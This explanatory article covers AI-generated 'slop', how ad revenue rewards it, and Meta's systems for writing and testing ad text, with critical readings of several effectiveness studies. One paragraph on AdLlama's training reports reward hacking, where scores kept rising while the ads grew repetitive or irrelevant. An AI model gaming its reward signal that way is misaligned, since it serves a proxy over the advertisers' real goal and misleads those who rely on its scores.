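# AI-generated advertising and low-quality synthetic content: costs, platform incentives and effects

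## What AI slop is and how advertising pays for content

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video produced wholly or mainly by a generative AI model. Since 2022, such models have cut the cost of producing one more article, picture or song to almost nothing. People use them to make advertisements, news stories, children's cartoons and a great deal of material whose only evident purpose is to make someone stop scrolling. "AI slop" is the common name for synthetic content that looks competent but is made in bulk with little effort, usually to win attention or money. Much of it reaches people through Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and similar platforms, which get most of their revenue from advertising.

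The word "slop" is much older than generative AI. Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) traces it from soft mud in the 1700s to food waste in the 1800s, and Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, found that users of the anonymous message board 4chan applied it to lazy films and other formulaic culture in the 2010s. After the first popular image generators came out in 2022, commenters on 4chan, Hacker News and YouTube began using it for AI pictures, according to The Star's *First came 'spam'. Now, with AI, we've got 'slop'* (2024). The programmer Simon Willison helped popularize the word in May 2024, and his *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (2024) took up a comparison with "spam", the earlier word for unwanted email. The American Dialect Society considered "AI slop" for its 2024 word of the year. It chose "slop" for 2025, as Zimmer (2026)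 announced in *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"*. Merriam-Webster and The Economist also chose "slop", according to Axios's *"Slop" to the top* (2025).

Dictionaries define slop by its low quality, but people disagree about quality. In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) doubt that any formal line separates slop from other content. They offer three properties that typical slop shares, much as family members share features.

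Superficial competence means that an item displays a skill that a person would need training to acquire, but has little substance, craft or intention to communicate. An example is a work memo with perfect grammar and no point. Asymmetric effort means that a simple prompt replaced nearly all the work the item would otherwise have needed, though its maker may have tried several prompts to get the effect. Mass producibility means that the item belongs to a system for making and distributing content at scale, even if each copy is meant for one person.

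### Four test cases

The "Shrimp Jesus" pictures, photorealistic images fusing Jesus with shrimp that spread across Facebook in 2024, are a clear example of AI slop. Making one required no skill in painting or photography. DiResta and Goldstein (2024) concluded in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* that the people posting such images wanted profit or clout and had no evident ideology. Some of the Facebook pages uploaded dozens of different images a day, according to The Conversation's *From shrimp Jesus to fake self-portraits*.

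Coca-Cola's Christmas advertisement of 2025 is harder to classify. A model generated the footage, but five AI specialists sorted through more than 70,000 clips in 30 days, TheWrap reported in *How Coca-Cola Made Its AI Christmas Ad* (2025). Landymore, in *Coke's New AI-Generated Ad Required 100 Staff and 70,000 AI-Generated Clips*, put the whole staff at 100. Coca-Cola's marketing chief said that production took about a month, compared with a year for a traditional shoot, according to The Decoder's *Coca-Cola once again turns to AI*. Landymore thought the result looked like garbage. Even if that is right, the film is a bad advertisement but hardly slop as Kommers and colleagues use the term, because it took more than a quick prompt to make and Coca-Cola could not have made a thousand more that week.

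Content farms publish large volumes of cheap material to collect advertising income. This kind of business long predates AI, and Scientific American compares slop with the output of Grub Street, the part of London where poor writers in the early 1700s produced whatever pamphlets and scandal would sell. A content-farm article written by a person may be as hollow as one written by a machine, but Kommers and colleagues exclude it because their definition of slop covers only AI-generated content. The exclusion makes some economic sense, since human writers have time to produce only so much and a model removes that limit. However, it also means that a reader often cannot tell from the page whether an article is slop.

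The last case is a private joke, in which someone asks a model for a photorealistic picture of a friend walking on the moon and sends it to that friend. The picture took one prompt and anybody could make many more like it, so on a literal reading it qualifies as slop. Kommers and colleagues expressly allow for personalized items, but they also describe slop as lacking communicative intent, which a joke between friends has. The picture is best classed as synthetic content but not slop, because the sender didn't produce it in bulk or seek an audience or payment.

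Effort and volume distinguish these cases better than quality does. Li and Banks instead base their definition on audience reactions. They collected 516 posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop" from six Reddit forums, up to October 2025, and coded what people said. Complaints about defects, such as fused limbs or cruelty to cartoon cats, were by far the most common. Some users rejected content simply because a machine had made it, while others said they enjoyed AI slop. Li and Banks therefore define slop as AI-generated content that has built-in defects, that platforms help bring about, and that audiences argue over. This is a convincing account of how people use the word, although several of the forums exist to collect AI failures and so attract people who are annoyed by them. The definition might well include the Coca-Cola film, and it would be hard to use for counting slop because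 an item could start or stop qualifying as opinion shifted.

### Sorting slop and measuring it

The fact-checking journalist Alexios Mantzarlis worried that "slop" would lose its narrow meaning and become useless, as "fake news" had. His *A tentative taxonomy of AI slop* (2025), published by the investigative outlet The Indicator, divides slop by form and by purpose. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026), a Columbia University report on a meeting of researchers and industry staff, describes the scheme in full. Expressive slop is openly artificial, and its maker expects the audience to know that. Deceptive slop does not make its origin clear and may fool someone who scrolls past quickly. When classified by purpose, political slop is meant to change minds or gain some social advantage, while economic slop is meant to make money, either by direct fraud or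 by gathering a following to sell to advertisers.

| | Expressive | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Cartoonish videos from Iranian diplomatic accounts mocking Donald Trump | A fabricated endorsement meant to win votes |
| Economic | Absurd talking-cat serials made for views | Fake breaking news made for views |

In this scheme, purpose means the maker's purpose, whatever the item is about. In December 2025 a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted an AI video of a coup in France that had not happened, and it drew more than 12 million views on Facebook. According to Weedon and colleagues, the boy had no particular interest in French politics. He had already tried whales falling from the sky and lions loose in Paris before finding that fake news worked. His video belongs in the bottom right-hand corner. The distinction is useful because a platform that stops paying for such videos removes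 this boy's motive but not a government propagandist's. It is difficult to apply to millions of posts, since intent is hard to see from outside. Form can be hard to judge too. Most people took Shrimp Jesus for an obvious fake, but some Facebook users did not realize that such images were AI-generated.

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, made the most careful attempt so far to find out whether software could recognize slop from the content alone. They asked 19 people from writing, journalism, linguistics, philosophy and language technology what makes a text slop, and identified seven faults from the answers: irrelevance, thin information, factual error, bias, repetitive or templated structure, incoherence and the wrong tone. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles, some by people and some by AI models, along with short AI-written answers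 to search queries. For each text, an editor first judged whether it was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages.

The editors hardly agreed on whether a text was slop. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. Kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer is much rarer than the other, but a second statistic that corrects for this reached only 0.21 at best. The editors agreed far more on where the faults were. Depending on the pair, between 64% and 80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with passages the other had marked. Texts with more highlighted faults were also more likely to be judged slop. The faults that mattered were tone, relevance and thin content in news, and factual errors and poor structure in search answers.

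Automatic tools could not reproduce the editors' judgments. Of the features Shaib and colleagues tried in statistical models, sentence structure worked best, scoring 0.64 to 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting. With the same instructions as the editors, three language models current in 2025 (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini) matched the editors' verdicts about as often as expected by chance. The models labeled 3% to 8% of texts as slop, while the editors labeled roughly 35%.

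That last failure is less serious than it looks, because no tool can reliably match a verdict on which the editors themselves disagree. Comparing the passages they marked is a fairer test. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about one fault at a time, it flagged something in 80% of the news articles, close to the editors' 82%. Shaib and colleagues read this as broad agreement about which articles had problems, but a tool that flagged four in five articles at random would score about as well. GPT-5's highlights covered on average only 3% of the text that the editors had marked. Newer models may do better. A narrower target also helps. *Science or Slop?* (2026) starts from the idea of superficial competence, counts six specific failures in AI-written research papers, such as sections that no other section refers to, and compares each paper with a human-written one on the same problem. Nobody has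 a comparable checklist for everything in a social media feed.

### How attention becomes money

Slop matters mainly because people can earn money from it. The basic unit of advertising is the impression, which is one showing of an ad or post to one person. The click-through rate (CTR) is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions. A conversion is the action the advertiser wants after the click, such as a purchase or a sign-up. CPM, or cost per *mille* (Latin for "thousand"), is the price a buyer pays for a thousand impressions or the income a seller earns from them.

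Impressions depend on the recommender system, the software that ranks what each user sees, usually by predicted engagement, meaning how likely the user is to click, watch, comment or share. An account does not need followers to profit from this. DiResta and Goldstein found that Facebook's feed recommended unlabeled AI images to people who did not follow the pages that posted them.

Creators then earn money in several ways. Under revenue sharing, a platform passes on part of its advertising or subscription income, usually in proportion to views or plays. Platforms often set an entry threshold. As of August 2026, TikTok's program required 100,000 views in the past 30 days, according to Li and Banks. A content farm can also forgo the platform's payments and use its posts to draw people to its own websites, where it sells the advertising space itself. 404 Media's *Facebook's Algorithm Is Boosting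 AI Spam* described how some of the Shrimp Jesus pages did this, leading people to AI-generated sites packed with ads. The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has found more than 8,300 AI-generated fake news sites in French, whose operators try to get their articles into Google Discover, the personalized feed on Google's mobile app.

How much a video earns depends heavily on where its viewers live. Weedon and colleagues cite reported YouTube rates of about $1 per thousand views in Pakistan and $5 to $7 in the United States, which gives producers anywhere in the world a reason to target Americans. Production cost matters even more. At $5 per thousand views, a video that cost $500 to make breaks even at 100,000 views, and one that cost $1 breaks even at 200. A creator making $1 videos can profit even if almost all of them fail, as long as the recommender system occasionally shows one to a large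 audience.

### The ad auction

The advertising money itself comes largely out of auctions. When a user opens a feed or a page, the platform has a slot to fill, and software compares the advertisers who want to reach that user. Many of them bid per click and owe nothing for an impression that nobody clicks. To compare such bids the platform converts each one into expected income per thousand impressions:

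expected income per 1,000 impressions = bid per click × predicted CTR × 1,000

A bid of $1 a click on an ad with a click-through rate (CTR) of 0.65% is worth $1 × 0.0065 × 1,000 = $6.50 per thousand impressions. If a better creative (the text, image or video of an ad) lifts the CTR to 0.76%, the same bid is worth $7.60, or 17% more.

The difference can decide who wins the auction. If a rival's ad is worth $7.00 per thousand impressions, the $1 bidder loses with the old creative and wins with the new one. Under a common payment rule, the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. The platform would then collect $6.50 per thousand impressions from the rival before the change and $7.00 from the $1 bidder afterwards, or about 92 cents a click. Real auctions also factor in quality scores and estimates of conversions, but a platform paid by the click still gains when people click on ads more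 often.

The advertiser's gain is less certain. Suppose 2% of clicks lead to a sale and the advertiser pays the full $1 per click. At a CTR of 0.65%, 100,000 impressions bring 650 clicks and 13 sales, at a cost of $50 per sale. If the new creative draws 760 clicks, but many come from idle curiosity and only 1.7% convert, the advertiser still gets about 13 sales and pays almost $59 for each. The platform earns $110 more. Bidding on conversions instead of clicks narrows the gap between the platform's gain and the advertiser's, provided the platform can predict conversions well.

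### Displacement and degradation

When content is cheap to make and advertisers pay for attention, producers have a reason to fill feeds with it, and platforms have reasons both to allow and to limit it. Whether this leaves anyone worse off is an empirical matter, and it involves two questions that need separate answers.

Displacement is the loss of work, income or audience that synthetic content causes for human creators. This causation is hard to establish. If illustrators earn less in a year when AI images multiply, the images may be responsible, or clients may have cut their budgets for other reasons. Only a comparison with similar workers who faced less competition from AI can distinguish these explanations. If Kommers and colleagues are right that people want more content than humans can supply, not every synthetic item replaces human work.

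Degradation occurs when synthetic content makes what people find, read and trust worse than it would otherwise have been. It can happen without displacement, for instance if every writer keeps their job but readers take longer to find a reliable answer. Counting AI-made uploads doesn't show whether degradation has occurred, because an upload that no recommender system shows to anyone can't mislead readers.

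## How advertising systems write, test and choose ads

A bookstore that wants more weekend customers can set up a Facebook ad in a few minutes. The owner types a line such as "Spend your weekend with a new book! Come visit the bookstore today." A language model suggests several rewrites, and the owner selects which to run, up to five versions in all. Each time someone opens the app, software run by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, narrows tens of millions of ads to a few thousand, predicts how that person would respond to them, and holds an auction. If the bookstore wins, one of its versions appears on the screen.

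*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) uses the bookstore to illustrate Text Generation, a feature Meta launched in November 2023. Advertisers can now hand over much more than the wording. In June 2026, Meta announced tools that need only context and guidance from the advertiser, according to *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026). Its Muse Image model, released that summer, makes pictures from a creative brief, the document in which an advertiser describes the ad it wants. Meta says the model understands complex briefs as a designer would, according to *Meta improves AI image generation tools for advertisers* (Hutchinson, 2026). Ads Creative Studio can turn one video clip into several by changing the sound, length, captions or final scene, according to *Meta Unveils Enhanced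 AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (MediaPost, 2026).

Hutchinson (2026) explained in *Meta outlines best practices for AI-generated multimedia ads* that Meta designed these tools for advertisers who make many variations and look for the best fit. One more version costs the bookstore almost nothing. Finding out which version works is much harder, and Meta's researchers have published two detailed accounts of how they do this.

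### Training a model on clicks

Meta built the first language model behind Text Generation by training Llama 2 Chat, a small open model with seven billion parameters, to imitate examples of rewritten ads. Another language model had written the examples by following instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question", and a later version of Meta's model was also trained on examples by human contractors. The training did not take into account whether people clicked on the ads.

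Jiang and colleagues next built AdLlama, a model trained on click data. The data came from an older Meta feature that let advertisers submit several handwritten versions of an ad's text. Many of those ads had the same image, title and target audience and differed only in the main text. The team kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions each and formed about 7 million pairs. In each pair, the version with the higher click-through rate (CTR) counted as the winner. Comparing texts only within a pair matters because a restaurant and a real estate agent get very different click rates for reasons unrelated to their wording.

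From these pairs the team trained a reward model, which is a model that gives any piece of ad text a score. The scores follow the Bradley-Terry rule, a standard way to turn wins and losses into ratings:

probability that y₁ beats y₂ = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Here y₁ and y₂ are two texts written for the same prompt x, and r is the score. If the scores are equal, each text has a 50% chance of winning. A text that scores 0.3 higher has a 57% chance, and one that scores 1 higher has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probabilities to the actual winners. Jiang and colleagues also tried predicting the CTR directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

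The finished reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it had not seen, compared with 50% for random guessing. That accuracy is low, perhaps partly because of the data. With 2,000 impressions each, a text with a true CTR of 3.3% will beat one with a true CTR of 3.0% only about 70% of the time, so the wrong text is probably labelled the winner in many pairs near the minimum size. The older feature also steered traffic towards promising versions while it collected the data, so some differences in CTR may reflect who saw each text as well as how good it was.

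In the final stage, the language model wrote rewrites, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization changed the language model in small steps so that high-scoring rewrites became more likely. The quantity it tried to make as large as possible was:

E[ r_θ(x, y) − β · KL(π_φ(· | x), π_ref(· | x)) − α · length(y) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The prompt, based on an advertiser's text |
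| y | A rewrite produced by the language model |
| π_φ | The language model in training, with adjustable parameters φ; π_φ(· \| x) is the probability it gives to each possible rewrite of x |
| π_ref | The reference model, a fixed copy of the language model from before this stage |
| r_θ(x, y) | The reward model's score for the rewrite; its parameters θ no longer change |
| KL | Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's; it is 0 when they are identical |
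| length(y) | The number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the rewrite |
| β and α | Weights that set how heavily drift and length count against a rewrite |
| E | The average over prompts, drawn from about 5.5 million human-written ad texts, and over the model's rewrites |

Without the length term, the model tended to write ads that were too long. Suppose α is 0.01 and two rewrites have the same drift. A 40-token rewrite with a score of 1.0 gets 0.6 after the length penalty, while a 70-token rewrite with a score of 1.1 gets 0.4, so training favors the shorter one.

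The drift term is meant to stop the language model from moving so far from ordinary ad text that it exploits errors in the reward model, which is right 57% of the time. Even so, after a certain number of training steps the scores kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant, a problem researchers call over-optimization or reward hacking. Jiang and colleagues dealt with it by choosing an earlier copy of the model, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small set of human judgments.

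### What the AdLlama trial measured

Meta tested AdLlama on 34,849 advertisers in the United States from February 16 to April 25, 2024. It randomly gave about half of them AdLlama and the rest the improved imitation model. Together they created about 640,000 ad variations. After adjustment for differences such as each advertiser's past click-through rate, advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than the others, at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%.

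The control group also had an AI writing tool, so the trial shows that training on clicks works better than training on imitation, but it did not test whether AI text beats human copy. Both models are also far less advanced than those advertisers use today.

The size of the gain is uncertain. The p-value was 0.03, and the 95% confidence interval implied by the published standard error runs from about 0.7% to 13%. Without the adjustments, the two groups' CTRs were 3.04% and 3.44%, a gap of 13%. The measure covered every click-seeking ad that an advertiser created in those ten weeks, including ads written without AI. Including those ads probably dilutes the effect, so the CTR of ads with AI-written text may have improved by more than 6.7%.

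Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, an average of 19.9 instead of 16.8, though no more ads. Jiang and colleagues plausibly take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. But Meta's delivery system favors whichever version of an ad performs best, so supplying more versions may also increase clicks, even if the average version is no better written. The trial can't separate this effect from the effect of better writing.

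All five researchers worked at Meta. They reported clicks rather than sales because conversions, which they would have preferred, were too rare to measure well. A click is only a rough measure of what the bookstore's owner wants, which is for people to come in and buy books.

### Writing many versions and testing them

AdLlama's training built the lessons of past campaigns into the writer. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, left the writer alone. They took an ordinary language model, paired it with a separate ranker trained on past experiments, and let real audiences make the final choice. Meta has used the system in its own marketing channels. It works as follows:

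1. **Generate.** The language model receives a human-written text and the instruction to write five alternatives that would do better on a chosen measure, such as opens or clicks.
2. **Rank.** The ranker, a small model trained on randomized tests from the same advertiser's account, puts the five in order. It uses the same Bradley-Terry rule as AdLlama's reward model.
3. **Refine.** The language model reads the ordered list, writes a critique of what separates the top from the bottom, and uses the critique to write five more versions. The ranker then orders all ten.
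4. **Test.** Many such runs take place in parallel. The best version from each goes to a human reviewer, and those that pass enter a live experiment.

Lee and colleagues found that one round of refinement worked best. They scored the texts with a second ranker, trained on experiments excluded from the first ranker's training data. After one round, the median text scored higher than 91% of the unrefined ones. Scores fell after the second and third rounds, which looks like a mild case of the over-optimization that affected AdLlama.

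The live test is an adaptive experiment, which shifts traffic towards the better versions while it is still running. The first batch splits the audience evenly. The system then uses Thompson sampling, which gives each version a share of the next batch equal to the probability that it is the best one. Suppose version A gets 20 clicks and version B gets 30, each from 1,000 impressions. If neither version was favoured at the start, the probability that B is better is about 92%, so B gets about 92% of the next batch. Version A gets the other 8% in case its lower click rate was due to chance.

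Their largest test compared 50 versions of a promotional email, 10 written by people and 40 by the AI system, sent to 5.1 million recipients. The best AI version had an open rate (the share of recipients who opened the email) 45.1% higher than the best human version, and AI versions took the first six places. But the version the ranker had placed first finished 43rd, with a lower open rate than the average human version, and the winning version had been 19th on the ranker's list.

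### How much better were the AI versions?

A clean sweep of the first six places sounds decisive, but 40 of the 50 entries came from the AI system. If origin made no difference, the chance of six AI versions at the top would be:

40/50 × 39/49 × 38/48 × 37/47 × 36/46 × 35/45 ≈ 0.24

So a sweep would happen by chance in about a quarter of such tests. The rest of the ranking doesn't favor AI much either. AI versions took 8 of the top 10 places, exactly their share of the entries, and 13 of the top 15, where 12 would be expected. Only 22 of the 50 versions beat the human average. Two of the top 10 were human, so at most 20 of the 40 AI versions beat that average, and a typical AI version was no better than a typical human one.

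The 45.1% lead is more impressive. If the three batches were of equal size, each version in the first batch went to about 34,000 people, which is too many for random noise to explain a gap that large. In two smaller tests, the best AI version led the best human one by 46.7% among 13 push notifications and by 36.2% among 32 emails. Most of the entries in those tests were also AI-written, and AI would win all three tests 48% of the time if origin made no difference. The repeated large leads are better evidence than the wins, and they suggest that the system occasionally writes something much better than its usual output.

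However, the best of 40 attempts will usually beat the best of 10, even when the same writer produces them all. Lee and colleagues didn't ask people for 40 versions, so part of the model's lead may come from having more tries. This matters for judging whether the model writes better than a person, but an advertiser may not care, because cheap extra tries are much of what a language model offers.

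The ranker's contribution is also uncertain. Lee and colleagues argue that it needn't pick the winner as long as it helps fill the test with versions worth trying. They point out that its top 30 contained five of the six versions that beat the best human one. A random 30 out of 50 would contain 3.6 of them on average, and five or more about 22% of the time. The ranker's top 10 contained none. But it had already chosen the AI entries from a larger pool and may have removed many bad ones there. Finding out would require a test that included AI versions the ranker had rejected.

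Advertisers have good reason to test ads, however useful the ranker is overall. One who sent the ranker's first choice to everyone would have done worse than with average human copy.

### Why testing is the bottleneck

People click on ads so rarely that even a simple comparison needs a large audience. Suppose an advertiser wants to know whether a new version raises CTR from 1.0% to 1.1%. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The number of impressions needed for each version is then about:

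n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two standards of certainty, and p₁ and p₂ are the two click-through rates. For rates of 0.010 and 0.011, the formula gives about 160,000 impressions per version. Testing fifty versions would take more than 8 million impressions and cost about $80,000 at a CPM of $10, which is more than the bookstore can afford to spend on improving one sentence. Because the difference between the rates is squared, an improvement half as large takes about four times as many impressions to detect.

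Improvements in sales are even harder to detect. If 2% of clicks lead to a purchase, a version with a CTR of 1% produces two sales per 10,000 impressions, and detecting a 10% improvement takes more than 8 million impressions per version. By contrast, if a fifth of recipients open an email, about 6,500 recipients per version are enough to detect a 10% improvement in opens. This helps explain how Lee and colleagues could test 50 versions at once, and is a reason to doubt that their method would work as smoothly for a small store selling through ads. They limit their claims to large advertisers with many past experiments and quick feedback.

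Adaptive testing loses fewer opens than an even split, but it still needs a good version among the candidates. Lee and colleagues simulated a test of 30 AI versions and the 10 human ones, using the open rates from their real experiment. With 100,000 recipients, an even split and Thompson sampling, which shifts recipients toward the versions that are doing better, both found a version better than the best human one every time. Compared with sending everyone the best version from the start, the even split lost opens equal to 44% of the human versions' average open rate, while Thompson sampling lost 16%. When the simulation included only the 10 AI versions the ranker placed highest, neither method could beat the best human version, because none of the 10 was better than it.

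Low click rates also rule out testing ads on one person at a time. At a CTR of 1%, a person would have to see the bookstore's ad 100 times, on average, to click once, and would lose patience long before that. A platform therefore can't test which of five sentences works best on a particular user. It has to pool data from many people and guess that this user will behave like others with a similar history.

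### Choosing an ad for a person and writing one

Much of what people call personalized advertising consists of predictions about ads that already exist. At Meta, a retrieval stage first cuts tens of millions of candidate ads to a few thousand (Meta, 2024). Larger models then predict how valuable each remaining ad would be to the user and the advertiser, based partly on sequences of the user's past behavior, according to Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026). The whole process must finish in less than a second, as Meta (2026) noted in describing one of its ranking models.

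Some systems with "generative" in their names choose ads but don't write them. Meta's Generative Ads Recommendation Model, or GEM, which Meta (2025) introduced as a large foundation model for ads, is one example. Another is the Generative Recommender, which the company announced in its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Older systems scored each candidate ad separately. The Generative Recommender uses language models to analyze the content of ads and a person's preferences together and predict the best ad for that person. If the bookstore has supplied five versions of an ad, the system can help decide whether one of them suits a given user, but it won't write a new one.

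Meta told investors that early pilots using language models to understand people's preferences raised one type of conversion on Instagram by 1%. It credited other improvements to the systems that choose ads, including GEM, with 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook. The company gave no details of how it measured these gains, so they are hard to compare with AdLlama's 6.7%. Still, they suggest that improving how ads are chosen can matter at least as much as improving how they are written.

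Tailoring means writing or altering a message for a particular person or trait. Some systems come close to this by assembling ads from parts. Google's responsive search ads, for example, take up to 15 headlines and four descriptions from the advertiser and pick a combination for each search. Google's AI Max feature, introduced in 2025, can also write new headlines from the advertiser's website and existing ads. Its output depends mainly on what the person is searching for, rather than on a broader profile of them.

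*Interactor* (2026) describes a similar search-ad system that went into general use in late May 2026. Models generate most of its titles, descriptions and images in advance. When somebody searches, the system scores the possible combinations, which can number in the thousands for a single ad, and shows the one it predicts will suit that person best. It writes new titles on the spot only for high-value traffic, probably because of cost. Writing a new title for every search would mean running a language model each time, when the person's attention is worth only a fraction of a cent.

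Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, has gone further with the system in *MAPS* (2026), which generates video ads on demand to fit the individual user and the product. In one part of Kuaishou's advertising business, it raised CTR by 4.88% and revenue per user by 12.89% over an older system that chose from a fixed pool of ads. The gains over a newer system were 2.87% and 9.85%. *MAPS* attributes the gains to generating ads instead of choosing them. But the videos were new as well as tailored, and users may simply have been tired of the old pool. Showing each user a video generated for somebody else would show how much the tailoring contributed.

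Even a system that can generate a video for a single viewer predicts what will appeal to that person from what other people watched and clicked.

### How many advertisers use these tools

Meta said in July that more than 9 million small businesses were using at least one of its AI creative tools by the second quarter of 2026. The number using image generation more than doubled in that quarter. These figures show that the tools are now common among small advertisers. They don't measure what share of the advertising the tools produce, since a store that let the software rewrite one headline may count the same as one that generates every picture.

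Meta also reported that Advantage+, its suite of automated advertising products, brought in revenue at an annual rate of more than $75 billion in the second quarter. The rate was $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land's *Meta profit drops 8% to $15.8bn as legal charges hit ad gains*. $75 billion is nearly a third of Meta's total advertising revenue at the second quarter's annual rate.

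Advantage+ automates the choice of audience, the placement of ads and the division of the budget, according to PPC Land. A campaign can use all three with photographs and text made entirely by people, so the $75 billion is not a total for AI-made ads. Meta told investors that Underneat, an Indian clothing brand, got 13% more purchases after switching to Advantage+. Meta listed automated audiences, placements and budgets as the features, but did not mention AI-made pictures or text.

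### Ads inside AI answers

Ads now also appear next to text that a model writes for the user. Google places them in and around AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many search results. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026, in labeled boxes below the answer, and said they would not influence the answers.

For now, chatbots mostly give advertising systems better information for choosing ads. A parent who asks a chatbot how to spend a rainy Saturday with a nine-year-old who loves dragons reveals far more than one who searches for "bookstore near me". A model could also write an ad for a bookstore into its advice, worded for that parent. Without a label, the parent could not tell which parts of the answer were advertising.

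## Whether AI-made and personally tailored ads work better

Meta's two experiments don't show whether a model makes better ads than a person. The AdLlama trial compared two AI models, and the test of 50 emails gave the AI system four times as many tries as the human writers. Other researchers have compared AI ads directly with human ones, mostly pictures and videos. Their results range from a 51% lead in clicks for the AI ads to clearly better results for the human ads.

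### New, edited and human-made pictures

Researchers at New York University and Emory University compared three kinds of picture ad: human experts' designs, the same designs edited by an image model, and new ads made from scratch by the model. They measured purchase intentions in a laboratory and clicks in a real campaign on the Google Display Network, which places banner ads on websites and in apps and videos. According to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, the new AI ads drew up to 19% more clicks than the experts' ads, but the edited ads did no better than the originals.

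Editing often meant giving an existing design a new background or face. People found the results less realistic, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. The researchers' explanation is that a model working from scratch can fit composition, color and perspective together, while an editing model has to work around the existing design. Ads did better still when the model also redesigned the product's packaging, according to the abstract in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), though a company can hardly use that result unless it is willing to change its packaging.

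The campaign was small for an online test. Dataïads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025* (2025), a blog post by a company that sells AI advertising software, reports 105,999 impressions and 4,026 clicks across ten conditions, all for beauty products. The click-through rate (CTR) was 3.73% for the experts' ads and 4.44% for the new AI ads, a gain of 19%. If each condition received an equal share of the impressions, the 95% confidence interval for that gain would run from about 5% to 33%. The AI ads probably were better in this campaign, but 19% is a rough figure from one kind of product.

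### Matched ads on Taboola

Taboola, a company that places ads on news sites such as NBC News and USA Today, supplied far more data. In July 2023 it released a free tool that made images with Stable Diffusion 2 and captions with GPT-3.5, both long out of date. In *AI in disguise*, Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) studied ads that ran between June and August 2023. AI images had a CTR of 0.76% and human-made images 0.65%, an apparent 17% lead for AI.

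A gap like that can arise even if AI images make no difference. Suppose a laptop campaign has a CTR of 1% and a bank's campaign has 0.5%, whichever kind of image they use. If the laptop campaign accounts for 52% of the AI images' impressions but only 30% of the human images', the average CTR is exactly 0.76% for AI images and 0.65% for human ones.

Exner and colleagues therefore compared "sibling" ads. These came from the same advertiser and campaign, started on the same day and led to the same page, but some had AI images and others had human-made ones. Advertisers tend to keep successful ads running longer, so the researchers also dropped all data from after the first ad in each group stopped. They then fitted a model of this form:

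log[CTR / (1 − CTR)] = group effect + date effect + β₁ × (AI image) + β₂ × (AI caption) + other features of the ad

The group effect accounts for whatever the siblings have in common, so β₁ reflects only differences within a group. The estimate is −0.040, with a standard error of 0.049. When clicks are rare, e^β₁ is almost the same as the ratio of the two click rates, so AI images were clicked about 4% less often than their siblings, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% less to 6% more. This is roughly a tie, and the interval excludes the 17% lead in the raw figures.

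Accounts of this study give very different sample sizes. The Technical University of Munich's summary uses the totals for the full data, which cover 305,121 ads, 7,074 advertisers and 16.4 billion impressions. The sibling comparison, which produced the tie, covers only 4,633 ads from 202 advertisers, with 369.5 million impressions and 2.5 million clicks. Taboola's *New Study* (2026) gives more than 500 million impressions and 3 million clicks, which matches neither set. Those figures may come from the December 2025 version of the paper, but the slides that Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues prepared for a 2026 forum still give 4,633 ads and 202 advertisers.

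Taboola commissioned the study, according to AdNews' *Study* (2026), while Taboola and the researchers call it a collaboration. Taboola provided the data and has an interest in advertisers using its tool. But the main result does little to promote the tool, since it removes the lead that AI-made ads had in the raw numbers.

Exner and colleagues also claim that AI images get more clicks than human-made ones if they don't look AI-generated. They asked five people to rate each of the 1,751 images in the sibling groups on a scale from "definitely human-made" to "definitely AI-generated". An AI image at the human end of the scale had a CTR about 33% higher than a human-made image with the same rating. The advantage disappeared just past the middle of the scale, close to the average rating for AI images. The overall tie therefore appears to combine AI images that did well with others that did badly.

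This doesn't prove that people avoid ads because they suspect AI. Human-made images that looked like AI also had a lower CTR in the raw data, at 0.55% compared with 0.67% for other human-made images. Raters associated strong colors with AI, and large faces and attractive composition with human work, so they may just have been sorting garish pictures from appealing ones. A better test would vary only how artificial the same picture looks.

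Small advertisers gained more from AI images than large ones did. Arbitrage advertisers, which buy clicks to bring readers to pages full of better-paying ads, got fewer clicks with AI images than with their own images. Exner and colleagues suggest that these advertisers had already perfected their routines for making and testing ads by hand.

### Searching for the best AI picture

In *Marketing Science*, Daviet and Nishimura used active learning to look for effective ad images. In this method, software predicts which untried images are likely to do well, tests some of them and uses the results to improve its predictions. Marketers at an outdoor-activities company generated background images for Instagram ads and removed those that didn't suit the brand. The remaining AI images had an average click-through rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's images, according to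 INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026).

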